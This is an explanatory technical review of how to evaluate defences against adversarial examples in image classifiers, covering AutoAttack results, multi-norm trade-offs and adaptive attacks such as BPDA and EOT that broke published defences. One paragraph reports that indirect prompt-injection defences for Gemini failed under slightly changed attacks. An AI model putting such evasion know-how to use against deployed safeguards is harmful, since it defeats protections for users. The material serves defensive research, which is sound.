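An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because one successful perturbation is enough to show that the network is vulnerable on that image. Different attacks often succeed on different images. On k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the input changes, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
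| APGD-CE | 39.99 |
| Targeted APGD | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| All four together | 18.50 |

Averaging the four separate accuracies would give 43.0%, more than twice the combined figure. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for reporting averages of this kind. Adding an ineffective attack also raises the average. FAB, for instance, found no adversarial examples on this network, so its accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

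If there is time for only one of the four attacks, targeted APGD is the safest choice. Across the re-evaluated networks, accuracy under targeted APGD was never more than 12 points above accuracy under the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, about 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD-CE.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, on 49 networks from recent papers. Its accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Six of the CIFAR-10 results show how much the ranking changed:

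| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Published robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 |
| PGD training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

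PGD training has the lowest published robust accuracy in the table but the third-highest under AutoAttack. The two defences with the highest published figures were less robust than PGD training under that attack. TRADES lost only 3.35 points, a typical loss for the adversarially trained networks that remained robust.

The failures were concentrated among networks that seemed to have avoided the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the seven with the highest clean accuracy all lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy. A new method that appears to raise both accuracies well above the TRADES trade-off curve therefore needs especially careful testing.

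The comparison leaves out defences from several research teams that did not supply their networks, and these may have been better or worse. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks from public code. Neither problem could plausibly explain differences of 30 points.

They also attacked nine settings of randomized defences, which can classify the same image differently each time. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step to reduce the noise, and left out FAB because its perturbations lie right at the decision boundary, where tiny random variations can undo them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

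### Signs that an attack is failing

One sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one. Against the k-winners-take-all defense, the black-box Square Attack left accuracy about 12 points lower than the best gradient-based attack. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which reduced accuracy to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks, or about 20 images in a test set of 10,000.

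The warning shows that the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples, but it does not prove that the defence is worthless. On a PGD-trained MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 90.57%. AutoAttack's combined figure was 88.50%, only 1.12 points below the published figure.

If a black-box attack is weak, its failure to lower accuracy below the white-box result is only weak evidence against gradient masking. For the β = 1 TRADES network, Zhang and colleagues transferred perturbations from a PGD-trained network, which left 70.14% accuracy, compared with 48.90% under white-box PGD. Transferred perturbations usually work less well than direct ones, so this result can't rule out gradient masking at β = 1. Square Attack would be a better check because it attacks the network directly.

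Running the attack with a very large budget also helps check whether it works properly. At an ℓ∞ budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey a single label, which is wrong for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. True robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 10%, and almost certainly zero, because the attacker has many other images to choose from. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy is missing perturbations that exist. This run tests only the attack, not the network's robustness at a realistic budget.

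A third sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets more steps, queries or restarts. The last measurement is then only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and the tester should continue until the accuracy levels off. But accuracy can level off even though a different attack would lower it further, as happened with PGD on the β = 6 network, so the next test should change the loss or the search method. Measurements of the search, such as FOSC, can help explain why an attack has stalled.

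### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on all submitted networks under the same budgets, which makes the scores comparable. A new entry needs a public paper describing the method, and the submitter must share the trained network. The maintainers can temporarily accept a submitter's own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

The leaderboard excludes three types of defence because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness:

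- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs to a few fixed values, give gradient-based attacks no direction.
- Randomized networks make gradients noisy and can give different answers to the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Networks that solve an optimization problem for every prediction make gradients very difficult or expensive to compute.

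Excluding randomized networks from the leaderboard is more cautious than the 2020 re-evaluation, in which Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for testing them. Croce and colleagues explain that averaging gradients over the randomness is often effective but may not be enough. They accept that the rules could bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

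Some new defences are still difficult to test with standard attacks. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a defence that compares each image's features with class averages, some of which depend on the other images in the batch. A small change to the input can shift these averages abruptly, which defeats gradient-based attacks. Wang therefore supplements AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute models, including the original classifier.

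The top leaderboard scores have risen well above the TRADES result of 53.08%. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 budget, trained with extra data, had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% under AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, reproduces a later copy of the leaderboard in which the top network has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% under AutoAttack. That copy is out of date, so the top score may now be higher.

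### Results below AutoAttack

RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy reported for each network. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, this is usually very close to the AutoAttack figure. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 by 0.01 to 0.06 points, or one to six images. On CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the accuracy of a leading WRN-70-16 from 42.67% to 42.66%.

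The gap can be larger when a defence adds an unusual component. MeanSparse, proposed in 2024, takes that same WRN-70-16 and inserts an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. The current CIFAR-100 page of RobustBench gives these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Lowest known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

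MeanSparse seems to improve robust accuracy by 2.11 points under AutoAttack. The network with MeanSparse has a lower accuracy under APGD combined with a technique that replaces a component's unhelpful gradient with that of a smoother approximation. By the lowest known accuracies, it is 0.41 points worse than the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore ranks it second, but *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still treats it as the top CIFAR-100 model, with 44.78%. Comparisons between networks from the leaderboard should use the lowest known accuracy.

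New attacks need testing on many networks before they can replace AutoAttack. Researchers often test them only on the original PGD and TRADES networks, where there is little room for improvement. Croce and colleagues found that the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues beat the second-best by only 0.03 points, a margin an attack could gain by suiting that one network.

Some researchers have tried to combine existing attacks better instead of inventing new ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes an automatic search for a combination of AutoAttack's components that succeeds often with few steps. The accuracy measured with this combination is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

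### What certified bounds add

A certified bound does not depend on how well an attack searches, so gradient masking can't inflate it. One method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that permitted perturbations could produce. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the model's prediction.

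These ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Suppose the true class's score is an internal value v and its rival's score is v − 0.1, where perturbations can move v anywhere between 0 and 1. The true class's score is always 0.1 higher. But a method that calculates the two ranges separately gets 0 to 1 for the true class and −0.1 to 0.9 for the rival. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the image.

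Training a network for certification narrows the ranges but sometimes greatly reduces accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a 2018 network trained with a provable defence had only 27.07% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.54% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein concluded in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations.

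On easier tasks, a certified bound can settle a comparison that attacks alone cannot. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, including the one with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack alone reduced each of the other eight to 92.97% or less. Their true robust accuracy can't be higher than that, so the certified network is more robust than any of them on this test set, and no later attack can change this. In the published figures, which were all based on attacks, one of the other eight ranked first with 97.35%, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 90.85%.

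## Testing against perturbations not used in training

A network that provably resists every ℓ∞ perturbation within its budget may still misclassify an image that is rotated by a few degrees or has a few pixels changed by a large amount. Its measured ℓ∞ robustness can still be accurate, because these changes lie outside the threat model. A stronger ℓ∞ attack would not reveal such weaknesses, so a tester has to try other kinds of perturbation.

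### How far robustness in one norm reaches

On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, but it excludes some much shorter ones that are concentrated in one color channel of one pixel. Changing that single value by 9/255 exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, although the ℓ2 length is only 0.035. Complete ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 therefore guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Complete ℓ2 robustness at 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2.3/255.

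Many ℓ2 perturbations fall inside the ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over k values, each changes by 0.5/√k. This is within 8/255 when k is at least 255, about 8% of the values in the image. Training against ℓ∞ attacks can therefore help against spread-out ℓ2 changes but do little against concentrated ones.

A linear classifier can resist an attack under one norm and fail under another. Suppose its weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and it classifies an image correctly by a margin of 0.4. If all the weight is on one pixel value, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 shifts the score by only 0.03, but an attack with an ℓ1 budget of 12 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes) can change that value freely and shift the score by up to 1, which is enough to cause an error. If the weight is equal on all 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by 1.74 and succeeds, while the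 ℓ1 attack shifts it by only 0.22 and fails.

### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that every classifier faces this conflict in a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals the label (−1 or +1) with high probability and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to η times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. The attacker can change the input by up to 2η in ℓ∞ norm or up to 2 in ℓ1 norm.

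Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, and let x₀ match the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₀ keeps its 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which can move x₀ by only 0.06. The ℓ1 attack can flip x₀ between +1 and −1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time on unmodified inputs. The ℓ1 attack barely affects this classifier, because the attack moves the sum by at most 2 and the average sum is 300. But the ℓ∞ attack can move the sum by 600, which reverses almost every answer.

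To show that no cleverer classifier does better, the proof constructs two attacks that produce identical inputs:

1. Start with inputs labelled +1 and use the ℓ∞ budget to lower every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of the class −1, while x₀ still looks like +1.
2. Start with inputs labelled −1 and use the ℓ1 budget to flip x₀. Again the weak features look like −1 and x₀ looks like +1.

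The two sets of attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one set is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, so the average accuracy under the best possible attacks cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier that ignores its input also reaches.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that the distributions they analyze are much simpler than real images, so the proof shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but not how severe it is for photographs.

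### The conflict on CIFAR-10

To measure it, they trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Two networks trained on one attack each. Two others trained on both attacks, using either the average loss or the larger loss for each image. The last column gives joint accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks:

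| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average of both | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Larger of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks has the highest ℓ∞ accuracy but by far the lowest joint accuracy of the four robust networks. Training on the larger loss instead lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.8 points, but raises joint accuracy by 44.7 points. Ignoring clean inputs, it gives higher overall accuracy once more than about 10% of attacks use the ℓ1 norm. The last two rows differ by only 1.7 points on 1,000 test images, which is weak evidence that one strategy is better.

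If resisting one attack did not conflict with resisting the other, a single network could in principle match both specialists and reach a joint accuracy of 66.2%. The best result is 5.1 points lower. The networks trained on both attacks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may have memorized more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

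An attacker who mixes perturbations can do more damage than one who picks a single kind for each image. Tramèr and Boneh scaled down a random rotation and shift, used the rest of the budget for an ℓ∞ attack, and kept the worst result. A network trained on whichever kind of perturbation gave the larger loss had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and they regard the smaller drop as consistent with that.

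### Measurement errors in an unfamiliar norm

Gradient masking can hide a weakness in a new norm even when the original measurement was sound. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and then attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2:

| Training | ℓ2 PGD (%) | Boundary Attack (%) | All ℓ2 attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| ℓ2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

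Under PGD attacks, the network trained for the ℓ∞ norm appears more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than the one trained for the ℓ2 norm. But the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, shows that the ℓ∞ network has almost no ℓ2 robustness.

The cause is in the network's first layer, where the strongest filters do not respond to pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black (value 0), so an ℓ∞ attack cannot activate those filters. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few black pixels above 0.3, but the filters' gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward that change. A test in a new norm therefore needs at least one attack that works without gradients.

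Training on more norms did not solve the problem. Networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together learned the same thresholds, and the best had a joint accuracy of 52.4%. Networks trained on just one of these norms reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8%, respectively, against attacks in that norm.

### Attacks held out of training

Even a model trained on many attacks may face one invented later. To simulate this, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) reserves six attacks for testing. One uses the ℓ1 norm. The others warp the image, perturb its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, with the attacker optimizing details such as the direction of the snowflakes.

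They adversarially trained 48 networks, mainly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their score for each attack compares a network's accuracy with a reference at six attack strengths:

score = 100 · (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

The reference at each strength is the best accuracy obtained by training against the same attack. A score of 50 therefore means that a network is half as accurate as one trained against the attack, so its accuracy need not be 50%. Testing several strengths matters because one ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist mild warping but failed badly under stronger warping.

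The results for ℓ∞ training were:

| Training budget (levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | Average score on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training in one norm with a budget of up to 4 levels improves robustness to very different attacks. Beyond 8 levels, the ℓ∞ score and the score on held-out attacks diverge. A trainer who chose the budget by the ℓ∞ score would pick 16 levels, and the resulting model would have 9.4 points less clean accuracy and be less robust to the held-out attacks than one trained at 4 levels. Kang and colleagues varied the budget and not β, so their results don't show whether a large β in TRADES has the same effect. The results are still a good reason to include some held-out attacks in a sweep.

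Training in the ℓ2 norm did better, with an average held-out score of 50.7 at 76.8% clean accuracy. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. Without any adversarial training, AugMix data augmentation raised an ordinary network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy.

Six attacks are a small sample of what an attacker could try. A revised version of the paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), expands the collection to nineteen attacks outside the ℓp norms, eighteen of them new.

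### Why averages mislead

Suppose a network has 50% accuracy under one attack and 45% under another, for an average of 47.5%. Its joint accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, depends on how much its failures overlap. If every image it gets right under the second attack is also one it gets right under the first, its joint accuracy is 45%. If it gets no image right under both, its joint accuracy is zero. In general, if the two accuracies are a and b, the joint accuracy can be anywhere from a + b − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

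In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, most images were either robust to both attacks or to neither. Accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5% under the two attacks allow a joint accuracy as low as 28.2%, but the measured joint accuracy was 61.1%. Other pairs of attacks may overlap less. Measuring the overlap requires saving the result for every image under every attack and counting the images the model classifies correctly under all of them.

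An average across perturbations is the right measure if attackers choose one at random, with known frequencies, before seeing whether it works. But an attacker who can try several on the same image needs only one to succeed.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, found a very large difference between average and worst-case results. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included perturbations bounded in three norms, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two attacks on the JPEG encoding and attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. Like Kang and colleagues, they divided each accuracy by that of a reference network trained on the same attack, here a ResNet-18.

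The best average score was 67.76 out of 100. The best worst-case score, which uses only the attack with the lowest ratio for each network, was 3.30. Since the reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the network with that score had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Its joint accuracy over all 180 attacks would also be at most 3.3%, because joint accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

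The two scores also favour different networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on three norms, with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 | below 2.47 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 only, with a million generated images | 91.79 | 65.44 | below 2.47 |
| Trained on the visual-similarity measure, best version | 72.47 | below 63.54 | 3.30 |

The TRADES network trained in a single norm comes within 2.3 points of the best average. It also beats the three-norm method trained without extra data, which scored 63.54, so additional images can matter as much as additional norms. Warping attacks were generally the hardest to resist. On one of the two, no network averaged above 38.48, even though that average covers mild as well as strong versions.

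In networks trained on the visual-similarity measure, the average score generally rose over the epochs while the worst-case score fell, mainly because of one warping attack. Selecting a checkpoint by its average score would therefore tend to favor a late one with a lower worst-case score. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although greater size usually improves robustness in a single norm.

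These worst-case scores depend on which attacks are included and the maximum strength tested. Adding a harsher attack can lower every network's score even if the networks stay the same. The results support the claim that each network has a serious weakness to at least one attack on the list, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would find it.

### Training on several attacks

With n kinds of attack, a trainer can combine their losses L₁ to Lₙ in three ways:

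- The average strategy trains on a weighted sum, w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ.
- The maximum strategy runs every attack and trains on the one with the highest loss for each image.
- The sampling strategy draws one attack at each update and trains only on that.

If two attacks produce losses of 1.2 and 0.9 on an image, equal averaging gives 1.05 and the maximum strategy uses 1.2. The maximum strategy has no explicit weights, but the budgets act as implicit ones, because an attack with a larger budget produces the highest loss more often.

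Extending TRADES in this way keeps β and adds the weights:

CE( f(x), y ) + β · [ w₁KL₁ + … + wₙKLₙ ]

Here KLᵢ is the divergence under attack i. If the weights sum to one, n attacks add n − 1 free settings to β. Trying four values of each takes 4 training runs with one attack, 16 with two and 64 with three, before any repeats with other seeds. A value of β tuned for one attack may be wrong for the sum, because the new attacks can produce much larger or smaller divergences.

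Generalist, which averages the weights of separately trained networks, has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues' version for several norms trains one learner on clean images, one on ℓ∞ attacks and one on ℓ2 attacks, so it needs two mixing ratios, while the two-learner version needs one.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of attacks if training runs all of them at every update. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* measured this with 21 attacks, three of them in standard norms and 18 others such as fog, blur and warping. It started from a network already trained on ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs. The robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, and the times are averages over three datasets:

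| Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | Weighted average robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90 | 33.51 | – |
| Random sampling | 84.62 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
| Adaptive sampling | 85.26 | 51.79 | 2,408 |
| Average of all attacks | 84.56 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, conflicting gradients adjusted | 84.44 | 52.07 | 47,824 |

Sampling gave almost the same result as averaging, but took about 40 minutes instead of about 13 hours. The adaptive version, the paper's own method, favours attacks whose recent use lowered their own loss or the losses of other attacks, but still occasionally tries rarely used ones. It beat random sampling by 0.38 points, which is about the standard deviation between runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from sampling itself.

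The "robust accuracy" in that table also depends on how the attacks are weighted. Each of the three norms has a weight of 6 and each of the 18 other attacks a weight of 1, so the norms contribute half of the average. On SVHN, the paper instead gives the larger weight to snow, blur and fog, to imitate driving conditions. Different weights could change the ranking of the methods, and joint accuracy cannot be determined from the averages.

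Fine-tuning on one attack after another works less well, because the network loses some of its earlier robustness. In the same paper, three epochs on a single attack often helped with that attack and hurt others. Training on attacks in the standard norms usually improved robustness to the other kinds, whereas training on most of the other kinds reduced robustness in the norms. The paper gives a simplified explanation. If the average loss over all attacks has a slope of size g and a maximum curvature of λ, a change to the weights of length s lowers the loss by about g·s·cos ψ and can raise it by up to λs²/2. Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of the new attack's loss and that of the average loss. The change is safe when

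s < 2g·cos ψ / λ

Attacks that conflict have a large ψ, which leaves little room before further training does harm. Switching attacks often keeps each move short.

New attacks will also appear after training ends. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that researchers know little about which other attacks a given defence will resist. It adds that stronger regularization can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks but also lowers clean accuracy, much as a larger β does. Another option is continual training, in which the network learns each new attack as it appears. Talluri describes a 2025 method that adds a penalty on the logits to preserve resistance to earlier attacks, but notes that it gives no guarantee against kinds of attack not used in training.

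Dai and colleagues define the defender's knowledge as every attack that informs training or model selection, so an attack used to select a model no longer counts as unforeseen. If a trainer uses fog attacks to choose between β = 3 and β = 6, the final test needs a different held-out attack, even though no network was trained on fog.

### How broad should a threat model be?

Tramèr and Boneh argue that a network should be judged on the perturbations it was trained to resist. Other researchers had described the ℓ∞ network's weakness in other norms as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, since the network does what it was trained to do. Their proof supports this view, because a defender cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to achieve a combination of robustness that no classifier can achieve. Stating a norm and budget also lets others test and refute the claim. A claim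 of robustness to "unforeseen attacks" sets no such limits, so any score for it depends on which attacks someone chooses.

Kang and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. They cite online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. These advertisers care whether the ad remains readable, not how far it is from an earlier image in the ℓ∞ norm. *Position* adds that most work on unforeseen attacks still focuses on changes people can't see, although visible ones can be just as useful to an attacker.

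The two sides disagree mainly about what the measurements are for. Comparing β = 3 with β = 6 as settings of an ℓ∞ defence requires the ℓ∞ result, and a failure under rotation doesn't make that result wrong. But anyone deciding whether to deploy the network needs to know which changes an attacker could make in practice. For that purpose, Kang and colleagues' results favour broader testing, since raising the training perturbation from 8 to 16 levels increased the ℓ∞ score but reduced robustness to the held-out attacks. Training against a single norm was still useful, as training at 4 levels tripled the held-out score of an undefended network.

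## Testing with attacks designed for the defence

Anyone can run AutoAttack while developing a new defence. If a research team tries many designs and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, it may unintentionally choose a design that AutoAttack fails to break but that doesn't resist perturbations.

Every fixed set of attacks has this weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding a network's output scores to extremely fine steps hardly changes its answers but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD fails. An attack that estimates the slope by comparing scores at different points still works.

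AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, so it would probably defeat this trick, but it can't defeat all of them. The k-winners-take-all network kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this kind to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step.

An adaptive attack avoids the problem because the evaluator designs it after seeing the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attack may do anything the threat model allows, and that a defender who later changes the defence needs a new attack. Reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier paper is therefore little better than running a fixed suite. Tramèr and colleagues found that defence papers often reuse attacks in this way.

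Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, a deployed language model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they found that many defences that did well on a fixed set of test cases failed after small changes to the attacks, and concluded that assessing a defence realistically requires tests adapted to it.

### When a fixed suite is not enough

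A finished TRADES network is an ordinary classifier, since β affects only its training. AutoAttack usually comes close to the best known attack on such networks, although a small β can still leave misleading gradients. Adaptive attacks matter more when a defence adds a component, uses randomness, cleans or rejects inputs, or trains with an unusual loss. In these examples from Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues, the ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255:

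| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original test (%) | Accuracy under an adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | CIFAR-10 | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Networks combined with an error-correcting code | CIFAR-10 | 57 | under 5 |

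Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding forward but replaces its abrupt steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding, probably because the defended model had been trained against a weak attack.

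Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the network classifies the image. PixelDefend does this with a generative model that is very hard to differentiate. But a purifier returns an image close to the one it receives, so Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

Evaluators attack randomized defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

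An evaluation of a randomized defence also needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomized classifier that got unmodified test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time on repeated runs. If the chance of an error is 7% on each run, an attacker who submits the same unmodified image 20 times will see at least one error about 77% of the time.

AutoAttack can't directly test a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, because the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. One such detector adds noise to the image and checks how much the class scores change. PGD tends to produce examples with unusually high confidence, and C&W produces examples so close to a decision boundary that noise changes the predicted class. The detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary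 image of another class. With EOT added, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the examples, although the detector's inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The classifier was not adversarially trained. The attack would probably work less well on one that was, because its scores are harder to match.

An unusual training loss can also make standard attacks fail. The Max-Mahalanobis loss trains a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class. The highest-scoring class then tends to have a score near 0 and the others about −200, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. An attack that divided the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. An attack that moved the image's features directly towards the centre of each wrong class lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

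### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been presented at one 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The robustness claims held up for the other two, PGD training and another form of adversarial training.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) followed with guidance on testing new defences, including a checklist of common mistakes. But a checklist can't ensure that an attack suits the defence. For example, a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through the items and counts the standard C&W attack as adaptive, along with an attack designed for its own model.

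By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, and the inventors of twelve confirmed the results. The team chose the defences for variety, so the results do not show how often defences fail in general. A circumvented defence can also still provide some robustness. One had 37% accuracy under the team's best attack, down from 55%.

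### How to design and check the attack

An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. State the claim so that an experiment could refute it, with the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the accuracy.
2. Find what the defence relies on by reading its code and testing its components separately.
3. Choose an objective that targets this part and rises only as the attack gets closer to success.
4. Check that the attack has converged.
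5. Save the adversarial examples, then use separate code to measure the perturbations and run the examples through the original defence.

A robustness claim should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing actual outputs with expected ones. The attack must also stay within the stated norm and budget.

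A complicated defence may depend mostly on one part. The randomized classifier described above combines three networks and scores each class by summing four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term with standard PGD reduced accuracy to below 5%.

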